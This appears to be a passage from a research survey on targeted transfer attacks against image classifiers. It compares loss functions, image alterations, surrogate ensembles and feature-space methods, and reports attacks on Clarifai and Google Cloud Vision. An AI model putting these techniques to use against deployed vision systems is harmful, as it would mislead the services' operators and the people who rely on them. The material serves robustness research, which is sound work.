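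In the three-class toy surrogate, the logit for C has weights (0, −1, −1), so the first input doesn't affect it. A cross-entropy attack aimed at C still lowers the first input, because doing so lowers the logits for A and B, while a logit attack leaves that input unchanged. With ε = 0.6, both attacks raise C's logit from −0.7 to 0.5. The cross-entropy attack lowers A's logit to 0.3, so the surrogate's label becomes C, but the logit attack lowers it only to 0.9, so the label stays A. A logit attack can therefore fail where a cross-entropy attack succeeds, because its loss doesn't include the other classes' logits. This is usually not a problem for real attacks, because their perturbation budget is much larger than the surrogate requires.

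An experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran for another purpose nearly isolates the effect of gradient direction. They started from random noise, put no limit on the perturbation and left out momentum, so gradient sizes did not carry over between steps. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy reached the target class 69.3% of the time, the logit loss 84.1% and the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss 88.1%. On VGG-16, the rates were 54.1%, 74.2% and 67.8%, respectively. With a sign step and no momentum, gaps of this size must come mainly from gradient direction. Rounding is a possible exception. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p_t rounds to exactly 1 once the competitors' combined probability falls below about 3 in 100 million, and the target's term then drops out of the cross-entropy gradient.

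The Carlini–Wagner margin provides another test because its gradient doesn't shrink with p_t, but it pushes the strongest competitor's logit down as hard as it pushes the target's up. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it did consistently worse than the logit loss, whatever the value of the confidence parameter κ, and early in the attack it also did worse than cross-entropy. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target logit, which would make the gradient's direction the cause. However, the margin seems to have overtaken cross-entropy later in the attack, so gradient size may still play some part.

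Such an effect most likely arises through momentum. The algorithm Li and colleagues published for their own attack adds raw gradients to the running total, without Dong and colleagues' normalisation. With a decay factor of 1, the total is then a plain sum. If the late gradients are a hundredth of the size of the early ones, it takes about a hundred of them to cancel a single early gradient, so the direction barely changes. Whether a vanishing gradient harms the attack therefore depends on whether the momentum code normalises the gradients. Even with normalisation, some noise curing remains under any loss, because one more gradient can't change the total much after 100 equally weighted ones.

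The same reasoning casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' objection to the Poincaré distance. They argue that its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the minimum. But a sign step changes each pixel value by the same amount however large the gradient is, and step size made little difference in their own tests. A weaker form of the objection could hold if the code adds up raw gradients, because the latest ones would then dominate the total and make the direction less steady.

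Zhang and colleagues state that only the direction of the gradient matters under a sign step, but most later papers still base their explanation on its size. *S⁴ST* (2024) writes out the cross-entropy gradient at the network's last layer and notes that it tends to vanish as the model becomes confident. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) both list vanishing gradients among the difficulties specific to targeted attacks.

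The direction of the logit loss also seems to depend less on the photograph. Zhao and colleagues used each loss to build one perturbation per target class, starting from a uniform grey image, and added it to all 1,000 photographs. With VGG-16, the photographs received the target label 65.9% of the time with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. With ResNet-50, the rates were 22.8% and 9.2%. A likely reason is that cross-entropy uses part of the budget to suppress the classes that compete with the target on the grey image, which differ from those that compete on the photographs.

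### Dividing the logits

*Logit Margin Matters* tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks with cross-entropy. The target class's lead over its competitors grew rapidly for a few iterations and stopped growing at around 10, after which all the leading logits fell together. With the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss, the lead levelled off slightly later, while with the logit loss it kept growing.

The simplest remedy in the paper keeps cross-entropy but divides every logit by a constant temperature T before the softmax. If the lead normally stops growing at 10, it should now stop at about 10T. The temperature also changes the gradient's direction by evening out the competitors' weights. A competitor whose logit is 5 higher than another's has 148 times its weight at T = 1, 2.7 times at T = 5 and 1.05 times at T = 100. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent after 300 iterations.

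| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 29.1 | 18.4 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 36.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 49.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 44.7 |
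| Logit | 71.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 |

At T = 100, cross-entropy performs almost exactly like the logit loss, although its gradient is only about a hundredth as large. *Logit Margin Matters* explains that at a high temperature all the competing classes have nearly equal weight, and their mean contributes almost nothing because the last layer's weights sum to almost zero across the classes. Only the pull towards the target remains, and the sign step ignores its size. This rules out the absolute size of the gradient as the cause, but shrinkage during the attack could still be responsible. A high temperature also prevents that shrinkage, which would matter if the momentum code adds raw gradients.

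Zhang and colleagues derived nearly the same loss in a different way. Their relative cross-entropy is the cross-entropy on one class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. For a target class, the logarithms cancel and leave −z_t plus the mean logit. They found that the logits of most networks add up to nearly zero, so this is practically the logit loss.

The attack works best at temperatures of 5 to 10, between the two extremes, where it still lowers the logits of competing classes but spreads the reduction over many of them. The exception is VGG-16 as a surrogate, where the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 7.8% at T = 5 to 11.7% at T = 10 and 13.8% at T = 20, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss.

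Since the best temperature depends on the surrogate, *Logit Margin Matters* also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. The gap after division is always 1, so the target's probability can't exceed 73%. This version reached success rates of 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 14.5% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, both slightly better than the logit loss.

Another version of the loss minimises the angle between the surrogate's final features and the target class's weights. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and 82.4% when combined with T = 5. Doubling all the features doesn't change the angle, so widening the lead by making the features larger doesn't reduce this loss. Its success suggests that a wider lead isn't valuable in itself. However, the angle loss reached only 0.5% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, and the paper doesn't explain why.

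The angle loss also did best against the least likely target class, with 66.3% compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and only 23.0% for dividing by the gap. The paper reports 7.0% for plain cross-entropy in this test, far below the 25.1% that Zhao and colleagues report for the same pair of networks, although the two papers' results for the logit loss are close.

Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tried to avoid choosing a temperature for each surrogate. With μ for the mean of an image's logits and σ for their standard deviation, they divide every logit by

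C = (z_max − μ) / (σT)

with T = 2 for all surrogates. Averaged over sixteen victims, one of which was the surrogate itself, the success rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | Logit | T = 5 | T = 10 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-50, slightly robust | 55.7 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 60.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

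The normalised loss's gain over a fixed temperature is small and perhaps within the noise. Another table in the paper gives 25.3% instead of 26.1% for what appears to be the same DenseNet-121 test, which would put the normalised loss below both fixed temperatures. Its lead over the logit loss is clearer. When Weng and colleagues combined each loss with a strong feature-mixing attack, the normalised loss was ahead by about four points on every surrogate except Inception-v3. When the attack also averaged gradients over darkened copies of the image, the normalised loss was slightly behind on all four surrogates, possibly because darkening changes the size of the features.

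### Suppressing the competing labels

In the toy example, the logit attack failed because A's logit stayed too high. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem on victim models in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*. They attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, with "church" as the target class. The surrogate's confidence in "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to zero, but the victim, Inception-v3, still gave that label a confidence of 0.87. More generally, labels that ranked high on the surrogate after an attack also tended to have higher confidence on the victims.

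Their attack starts by adding a mild untargeted term to the logit loss:

loss = −(z_t − 0.2 z_y)

Zeng and colleagues use a loss that lowers the true class's score with a fifth of the weight given to raising the target's. After 150 of the 200 iterations, the attack also begins to suppress ten other high-confidence labels. Some of these resemble the target. If the target is "bulbul", they may include other birds such as "jay", and suppressing "jay" would weaken features that the two classes share. To avoid this, Zeng and colleagues use only the part of the suppressing gradient that is perpendicular to the main gradient.

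This concern about shared features could also explain why ordinary cross-entropy transfers poorly. Late in an attack, the non-target classes with the highest probabilities may well be those that resemble the target. Subtracting their gradients removes features that might have led the victim model to predict the target.

The method achieved higher targeted success than the logit loss when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (74.9% against 70.0%) and in the other direction (48.1% against 42.6%). It made little difference when the surrogate was VGG-16 or Inception-v3. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the least likely target classes transferred slightly more often than random ones, contrary to the usual pattern. Zeng and colleagues found that victim models were less likely to restore the original label in this case.

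*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) makes a similar criticism of the logit loss, which does not penalise the true class's logit and so can let it rise. The paper's balanced logit loss accounts for both the true and target classes. The paper also proposes an "adversarial optimisation scheme", which transforms the logits before they enter the loss and is meant to counter both the shrinking gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss. It claims considerable improvements in targeted transfer on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

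Since then, researchers have mostly added other terms to these losses. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite images, combines the logit loss with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values of the perturbation. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) builds an untargeted example alongside the targeted one and uses its gradients to hinder the targeted perturbation, which then has to succeed despite the interference. It also pushes the image's internal features away from the regions of competing classes. The paper reports a 16.1% improvement in targeted transfer over earlier attacks that use competing perturbations.

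## Averaging gradients over altered images and over several surrogates

An attacker who wants a chosen label to transfer needs a gradient that doesn't depend too closely on one photograph or one network. The usual way to get one is to average. The attacker alters the image at random, or uses several surrogates, and follows the direction that helps on average:

G(x) = E[ ∇_x loss_s(T(x), t) ]

Here T is a random alteration, s is a surrogate, and E is the average over both. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that change with T or s, and it preserves the parts common to all of them.

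A small calculation shows how much a few surrogates could help. Suppose each network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a shared part and a private part, with the private parts at right angles to each other and to the shared part. If ρ is the cosine between two networks' gradients, the average over n surrogates has this cosine with the gradient of an unseen victim:

ρ / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. With ρ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.020 for one surrogate, 0.039 for four and 0.141 for infinitely many. Four surrogates would nearly double the alignment but take four times the computation. These figures are only a rough guide, because real gradients don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly and an attack takes hundreds of steps.

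Averaging over altered inputs began as a way to make adversarial examples keep working in the physical world. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises an example over a distribution of viewpoints, lighting conditions and other changes. Its 3D-printed objects made a standard ImageNet classifier give a chosen label from many angles. Transfer attacks use the same idea to fool other models.

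### Random resizing and padding

The most widely used alteration comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) and usually goes by the name DI, for diverse inputs. The targeted update is

x_{k+1} = Clip{ x_k − α sign(∇_x loss(T(x_k), t)) }

At each step, with probability p, T resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random around the edges. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Backpropagation runs through the resizing as well as the network, so the gradient still has one entry for each pixel value of the unresized image.

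At p = 0 the attack is plain I-FGSM. At p = 1 the surrogate receives only altered images, which tends to raise success on victims and lower it on the surrogate. A common choice for p is 0.7. The 2018 paper also reports results for rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

DI computes only one gradient per step, so the averaging happens across steps. Momentum adds up gradients from differently resized copies, and even without momentum the small steps accumulate in the image. DI therefore adds very little computing time. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, timed 900-step attacks on one graphics card at 0.28 seconds per image without DI and 0.29 with it.

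### Smoothing the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, averaged over shifted copies of the image instead. Written for a target class, their objective is

minimise Σ_{i,j} w_ij loss(T_ij(x'), t)

where T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and w_ij is the weight of that shift. With shifts of up to k pixels each way, there are (2k + 1)² copies, or 225 for k = 7. Computing a gradient for each would be slow.

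Their shortcut, called the translation-invariant method or TI, needs only one gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy is the loss gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same amount. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at the shifted image is almost the same list of numbers as the gradient at the original. The sum then consists of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is a convolution with a fixed kernel W made from the weights:

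x_{k+1} = Clip{ x_k − α sign(W * ∇_x loss(x_k, t)) }

The convolution replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the perturbation becomes smoother.

The shortcut assumes that a network's gradient stays in place when the image shifts. Dong and colleagues support this by showing that the loss changes little under shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't show that the gradient stays in place. If the loss didn't change under shifts, the gradient would shift along with the image. Moving it back would then return the original gradient, so averaging over all the shifts would involve no smoothing. Smoothing may still help for another reason, for instance because it removes fine detail that other networks ignore.

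In their untargeted tests with four surrogates, adding a 15×15 kernel to DI and momentum raised the average success rate against eight defences from 62% to 82%. A kernel that gave larger shifts less weight worked better than a uniform one. Against undefended models they used a 7×7 kernel, and Zhao and colleagues used a 5×5 one for their targeted attacks.

### Why resizing matters most for targeted transfer

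Zhao and colleagues found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, that TI or momentum alone made little difference, and that combining all three worked best. They suggest that DI does better than TI because it draws new random parameters at every step, whereas TI applies the same kernel throughout. Momentum stabilises the direction of the updates, but it can't make a gradient point more accurately towards the target class.

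The formulas suggest the same explanation. TI filters a gradient that the attacker has already computed, so it adds no information about how the surrogate responds to other versions of the image. Each DI step does add some, and momentum can combine that information over many steps. When every step uses the same unaltered view, momentum has little new to combine.

Peng and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack 14 victim models of other designs. An attack with momentum and smoothing reached the target class 0.8% of the time, and adding DI raised this to 22.4%. Untargeted attacks depend on DI much less. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack with momentum alone fooled the 12 victims 33.1% of the time on average, compared with 45.6% with DI added and about 34% with TI added.

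*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust, and that resizing causes most of the reduction. The paper defines its attacks as untargeted, so the finding may not apply to targeted attacks on slightly robust surrogates, which have done well with random resizing.

### Stronger alterations of the whole image

*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) introduces object-based diverse input (ODI), which makes the altered copies more varied in the hope that this might help more. The method is motivated by the fact that people can usually recognise a picture printed on promotional merchandise, even though the object bends it, the lighting changes its colours and part of it is out of view. If an adversarial image really looks like the target class to a model, the model should still give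 that label when the image is wrapped around an object.

At each step, ODI renders the current image onto a randomly chosen 3D object, with a random viewpoint, random lighting and a noisy background, and computes the gradient through the rendering. Like DI, ODI averages gradients over successive steps, but each rendering is slow. Peng and colleagues measured a success rate of 58.1% for ODI and a time of 4.08 seconds per image, 14 times as long as DI.

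They then found that random scaling alone worked better than DI's combination of resizing and random padding. They explain this with what they call the self-universal hypothesis. A photograph usually contains more than the object in its label, and a network's predictions change as the image is scaled because different parts of the scene become prominent. A perturbation that turns all of these predictions into the target class should depend less on features particular to one network.

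Their full method, S4ST, has three parts:

- It scales the image by a random factor between about 0.53 and 1.9, with probability 0.9. A smaller image gets padding, and for a larger factor the method crops a random region and enlarges it to full size.
- Before scaling, it applies one random change to the whole image, such as a flip, a rotation or added noise.
- It splits the image into six blocks and scales each one separately.

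The table gives targeted success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Every row includes momentum and smoothing.

| Alteration at each step | Seven convolutional victims | Seven transformer victims | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| DI | 32.8 | 12.0 | 0.29 |
| ODI | 73.7 | 42.5 | 4.08 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks | 77.2 | 42.9 | 1.14 |
| Random scaling | 68.6 | 40.8 | 0.31 |
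| S4ST | 89.2 | 70.3 | 0.41 |

Random scaling comes within a few points of ODI on the transformers and takes less than a tenth of the time. S4ST's lead is probably slightly inflated, because Peng and colleagues tuned its settings on ResNet-50 but left the other methods at their published settings. However, S4ST kept its lead without further tuning when they switched surrogates, reaching 71.7% with DenseNet-121, compared with 49.9% for the best competing method.

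Peng and colleagues found that targeted attacks gain from stronger alterations, provided the attacks run long enough. Earlier authors had followed the rule that alterations should leave the surrogate's loss nearly unchanged, so that the gradient would remain accurate. Stronger alterations make the gradient vary more from step to step, so the attack needs more steps to average out the variation. Peng and colleagues used 900 iterations, three times the usual number, and the strongest methods benefited most from the extra steps.

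Their experiments also suggest that a better loss can't replace this averaging. When the image wasn't altered, targeted transfer stayed near zero with every loss they tried. They also say that the choice of loss makes only a minor difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-point gap that Zhao and colleagues measured between cross-entropy and the logit loss when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The loss may matter only once the attack includes enough variation.

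### Crops and local regions

A universal perturbation works on many images, and highly universal perturbations also tend to transfer well between models. Finding one normally takes a large collection of images. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei and colleagues instead looked for a perturbation that works on different regions of the same image, and introduced the term "self-universality" for this property.

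At each step, their attack takes a random crop of the perturbed image and feeds it to the surrogate alongside the whole image. It then minimises

loss(x', t) + loss(crop(x'), t) − λ cos( F(x'), F(crop(x')) )

where F is the output of an intermediate layer and λ sets the weight of the last term. The first two terms average the gradient over a global and a local view. The cosine term encourages the surrogate to respond to both views with similar features, which should happen if the target's features dominate in each. Two images per step roughly double the cost.

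The gain over the logit attack is modest. *Everywhere Attack* (AAAI 2025) compares the two methods with DI, TI and momentum added to each. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on four victims rose from 38.6% to 42.2%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the same method produced the target class on VGG-16 6.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% in *Everywhere Attack*. The most likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark adds momentum to most methods but doesn't use DI. If so, the crops and the feature term can supplement random resizing but not replace it.

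*Everywhere Attack* extends the use of local views because different networks rely on different parts of an image to detect the target class. In one example, the surrogate VGG-16 detected a "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the image and didn't detect one there. This mismatch is less of a problem for the true class, which different networks tend to locate in the same place.

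Since the attacker can't know where the victim will look, the method tries to put the target class in every region:

1. Apply DI to the current image and divide the result into a 4×4 grid.
2. Pick 9 of the 16 blocks at random.
3. Place each block in an otherwise blank image, filled with the dataset's mean colour.
4. Feed these nine images and the whole image to the surrogate, and take one step that lowers the loss on the target class across all ten.

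This means each step takes about ten times as much computation. The method works with any loss, and the paper adds it to six existing attacks. Perturbations built on a plain grey image with "chickadee" as the target suggest that the method works as intended. The logit attack alone produced one large bird, and adding the local blocks produced at least four small ones.

The paper also compares the two models' attention maps, which are heat maps of the regions that matter most for the label, and measures how much of the victim's map the surrogate's map covers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the coverage rose from 0.378 to 0.645. But coverage rises whenever the surrogate's map spreads out, even at random, so this is weaker evidence than the success rates.

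### Mixing in features from other images

Clean feature mixup (CFM), a method from 2023, alters the surrogate's internal features instead of the pixels. It blends the perturbed image's feature maps with those of other, unaltered photographs from the same batch. According to Wang and colleagues, it does this at random after certain convolutional layers and after every fully connected layer. The other photographs' features contain evidence for their own classes, so the perturbation has to produce the target class despite that evidence. Because the mixture changes from step to step, the attack averages over different combinations of competing features.

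Unlike DI and ODI, CFM needs other images. The features of these images stay the same throughout the attack, so the attacker can compute them once, and each step still needs only one backward pass.

*Everywhere Attack* tests these methods under the same conditions, with 200 iterations and a budget of 16. Each cell gives the targeted success rate in per cent, averaged over four victim models, first without and then with the local blocks.

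| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1 / 36.8 | 8.7 / 30.5 | 0.2 / 10.2 | 1.5 / 6.0 |
| Logit | 38.6 / 49.7 | 24.2 / 38.5 | 7.7 / 15.2 | 2.1 / 8.4 |
| Self-universality | 42.2 / 50.7 | 28.8 / 39.8 | 9.6 / 16.0 | 3.0 / 7.8 |
| CFM | 60.9 / 69.8 | 51.6 / 61.4 | 17.7 / 26.1 | 12.7 / 26.8 |

CFM alone does better than the logit attack with local blocks on every surrogate, though it uses far fewer gradient computations. It helps most where transfer was hardest. For transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the success rate was 9.1% with the logit attack, 41.4% with CFM, and 55.3% with CFM and local blocks together.

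With the local blocks, the self-universality method is only about one point ahead of the logit attack on ResNet-50, and slightly behind on Inception-v3. Self-universality and the local blocks both rely on local views, so they probably provide much of the same benefit. CFM and the local blocks overlap less, since combining them works better than using either alone.

Every attack in the comparison runs for 200 iterations, but an attack with the local blocks processes ten images per step, so part of its gain could come from the extra gradient computations. The extra computation can't explain all of the gain, because the logit attack improves only slowly after its first 100 steps.

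Transformations designed for untargeted attacks can outperform those designed for targeted ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests on seven ordinary victims, L2T, which was meant for untargeted attacks and learns a combination of transformations as the attack runs, averaged 77.6%, compared with 54.0% for *Everywhere Attack* and 21.9% for ODI. These results contradict their conclusions that transformations made for targeted attacks generally do better and that *Everywhere Attack* is the state of the art. They fit Peng and colleagues' view that variety in the image is what matters, whatever the transformation's original purpose.

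### One perturbation for several surrogates

Averaging over models follows the same reasoning. Liu and colleagues proposed that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, and wrote the first ensemble objective for targeted attacks:

minimise −log( Σ_s α_s p_t^(s) ) + λ d(x, x')

Here p_t^(s) is the probability that surrogate s gives the target class, and the weights α_s sum to 1. They used equal weights and, as in their other attacks, set λ to 0.

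This objective averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The paper that introduced momentum proposed averaging the logits or the losses instead:

| What the attacker averages | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | −log Σ_s α_s p_t^(s) |
| Logits | Cross-entropy on t, computed from Σ_s α_s z^(s) |
| Losses | −Σ_s α_s log p_t^(s) |

The three objectives differ in how much weight they give a surrogate that resists the attack. Suppose one of two equally weighted surrogates gives the target class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 1%. The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the two networks' directions towards the target. With averaged probabilities, the weights are 0.099 for the first network and 0.011 for the second, so the network the attack has already fooled gets nine times as much weight. Averaging the losses instead gives weights of 0.05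 and 0.495, so the network it hasn't yet fooled gets about ten times as much.

Averaging logits gives the two surrogates equal weight, apart from differences in the scale of their logits. A large lead for the target class on one network can make up for a deficit on the other. If the target's logit is 10 above a rival's on the first network and 4 below it on the second, it is 3 above on average, and the ensemble predicts the target even though the second network doesn't.

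For the logit loss, averaging the logits and averaging the losses are equivalent, because both give −Σ_s α_s z_t^(s). This algebra shows which surrogates each objective favours, but not which objective produces the most transferable attacks. Averaging losses most strongly favours fooling every surrogate, but a surrogate that is hard to fool may be unlike the victim, so fooling it may not help the attack transfer.

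Liu and colleagues' results show the problem of the resistant surrogate. When VGG-16 was one of the surrogates, it gave their ensemble images the target label at least 97% of the time, but GoogLeNet did so only 63% to 77% of the time when it was a surrogate. They point out that the objective doesn't directly require any single network to give the label. Their procedure may have reduced the imbalance, though, because it computed a separate Adam update for each network and summed them. Adam rescales each update, so a network with a small gradient could still have a large effect.

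### Success on networks outside the ensemble

Liu and colleagues left out each of their five networks in turn, built images on the other four, and tested them on the one left out. The table compares the resulting success rates, in per cent, with the best rate that any single surrogate achieved on the same victim.

| Victim | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates | Untargeted, four surrogates |
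|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 | 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 94 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 95 |

For the first time, a large share of chosen labels transferred between ImageNet networks, from 11% to 46% depending on the victim. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time with smaller changes, a root-mean-square of about 17 on the 0–255 scale compared with about 30 for the targeted images. The single-surrogate images in the table were also changed less, by about 23, but that doesn't explain their lower success. Even with changes of about 31, targeted images built on one surrogate transferred at most 5% of the time.

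The benefit of using an ensemble also depended on the optimiser. When Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step on the ensemble, targeted attacks transferred no better than those made with one surrogate.

The ensemble worked best on the ResNets. When one ResNet was the target, the surrogates included two others, but there were no similar models among the surrogates for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Similarity between the surrogates and the target made little difference to the untargeted attack, but the targeted success rate on GoogLeNet was only a quarter of that on ResNet-50.

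In the usual ensemble test, with three Inception-type networks and three ResNets, the victim always resembles some of the surrogates. This makes the test so easy that it no longer distinguishes the logit loss from cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues found that after 100 iterations, the logit attack reached the target class 88.1% of the time on average, and cross-entropy 87.7%.

In the next test, no surrogate had an architecture similar to the victim's. This is closer than the easier test to the situation of an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture. The logit loss now far outperformed cross-entropy, though both did substantially better than with one surrogate. The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss did worse than the others in some cases, and Inception-v3 was again the hardest victim to attack.

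Using several surrogates can help even if they closely resemble each other. In a test with ten target classes, Zhao and colleagues compared a single ResNet-50 with four ResNets of different depths. With a budget of 16, the logit attack's success rate rose from 75.9% to 99.4% on DenseNet-121 and from 72.5% to 97.7% on VGG-16. With a budget of 8, it rose from 44.5% to 92.6% on DenseNet-121 and from 46.8% to 87.0% on VGG-16, so four surrogates with half the budget did better than one with the full budget.

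The two kinds of averaging also work well together. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with two ResNets, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 as surrogates, again on victims of other designs. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent, averaged over the same 14 victims.

| Alteration at each step | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| ODI | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| S4ST | 79.8 | 94.7 |

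Using four surrogates without altering the image did worse than using DI with one, which achieved 22.4%. An attacker with limited computing power should therefore vary the image first, since each extra surrogate needs its own forward and backward pass and memory for its weights. But adding surrogates improved even the strongest alteration, S4ST, especially on transformers, where the larger ensemble raised its result from 70.3% to 91.2%.

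Researchers have also tried to improve on equal weights, though mostly for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the weights or correct the gradients outperform simple averaging. But only one of the four they cite scored higher than the plain ensemble in their benchmark, by 0.3 percentage points. A method that samples many variants of the surrogates did much better, raising average untargeted success on four transformers from 54% to 71%. This suggests that adding more varied models may help more than adjusting the weights given to a few.

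### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Liu and colleagues tested their ensemble images on Clarifai.com in 2016, without knowing its model, training data or set of labels. They submitted 100 targeted images built on VGG-16 and 100 built on an ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. Clarifai gave labels close to the target for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images, and labels unrelated to the true class for 57% and 76%, respectively.

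The researchers judged which labels counted as close to the target class. When the target was "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, Clarifai labeled an altered photograph of rose hips "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". When the target was "sea lion", it labeled an altered photograph of a pug "sea seal" and "ocean". The ensemble images also had larger perturbations, about 31 compared with 24, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

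Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision using four surrogates. With the logit loss, the attack had a targeted success rate of 18% and an untargeted rate of 51%. With cross-entropy, the untargeted rate was also 51%, but the targeted rate was only 7%. The logit loss made the images more likely to produce the chosen label without making them more disruptive in general.

Zhao and colleagues measured these rates by a looser standard than the usual test. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%, and they counted a targeted success if the target or a class with a similar meaning appeared anywhere in the list.

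Later attacks on the same service used stronger averaging. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, *Everywhere Attack* reports a targeted success rate of 6% for the logit attack, 11% with the local blocks, 26% for CFM and 47% for CFM with the blocks. Peng and colleagues report 57% for S4ST with one surrogate and 70% with four, but they used only five target classes and counted "dog" as a success for "bulldog". With the added surrogates, the rate rose from 56% to 88% for "bulldog" but fell from 63% to 54% for "goose".

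## Matching internal features and training perturbation generators

The averaging methods vary the image or the network, but their goal is still to raise the surrogate's score for the target class. Since 2019, researchers have also tried to make the image's features inside the surrogate resemble those of the target class. Many of their later methods replace the step-by-step search for each image with a generator, a network that the attacker trains once and can then use to perturb any photograph in a single pass.

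### Moving towards the features of another photograph

Each layer of a classifier turns the image into a new list of numbers, called the features at that layer. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, chose one layer and moved an image's features towards those of a photograph from the target class. If f_l(x) stands for the features at layer l and x_t for the target photograph, their Activation Attack minimises

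‖ f_l(x') − f_l(x_t) ‖_2

with the usual momentum updates. It takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, and the class scores play no part.

The attack assumes that a small perturbation can move the features far enough to change the label, that the surrogate and the victim have learned similar features, and that the target class lies in roughly the same direction from the photograph in both networks. An untargeted attack does not need the last assumption.

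On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 18 on the 0–255 scale, the attack made ResNet-50 predict the chosen label for 75.1% of images crafted on DenseNet-121, compared with 42.5% for a momentum attack on the class score. On ImageNet, the rates were only 2.6% and 2.3%. The same ImageNet images raised ResNet-50's error rate from 47.8% to 80.6%, so the feature loss moved them out of the true class much more effectively, but rarely into the target class.

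Part of this failure happened on the surrogate itself. Of the images that the surrogate classified as the target class, 8.6% transferred to the victim. Since only 2.6% of all images succeeded on the victim, the surrogate can have classified at most 30% of them as the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of their ImageNet network separated the classes well, so an image's features can move close to those of one photograph of a class without the network predicting that class. They also chose the photograph whose features were furthest from those of the starting image, out of 20 from the target class, which probably made the task harder.

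### A small classifier for each layer and class

A single photograph is a poor guide to a whole class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, therefore trained a small network, g, to estimate the probability that the features at layer l come from an image of class t. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output, and it learns from the ImageNet training photographs. Their feature distribution attack (FDA) then changes the image to minimise the binary cross-entropy

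−log g_{l,t}( f_l(x') )

The gradient runs back through g and the first l layers of the surrogate, and never reaches the surrogate's own output layer.

Two variants add a second aim. FDA+ms also lowers the estimated probability of the true class y, and FDA+fd also moves the features away from where they started. In the form to be maximised, they are

FDA+ms: λ g_{l,t}( f_l(x') ) − (1 − λ) g_{l,y}( f_l(x') )

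FDA+fd: g_{l,t}( f_l(x') ) + η ‖ f_l(x') − f_l(x) ‖_2 / ‖ f_l(x) ‖_2

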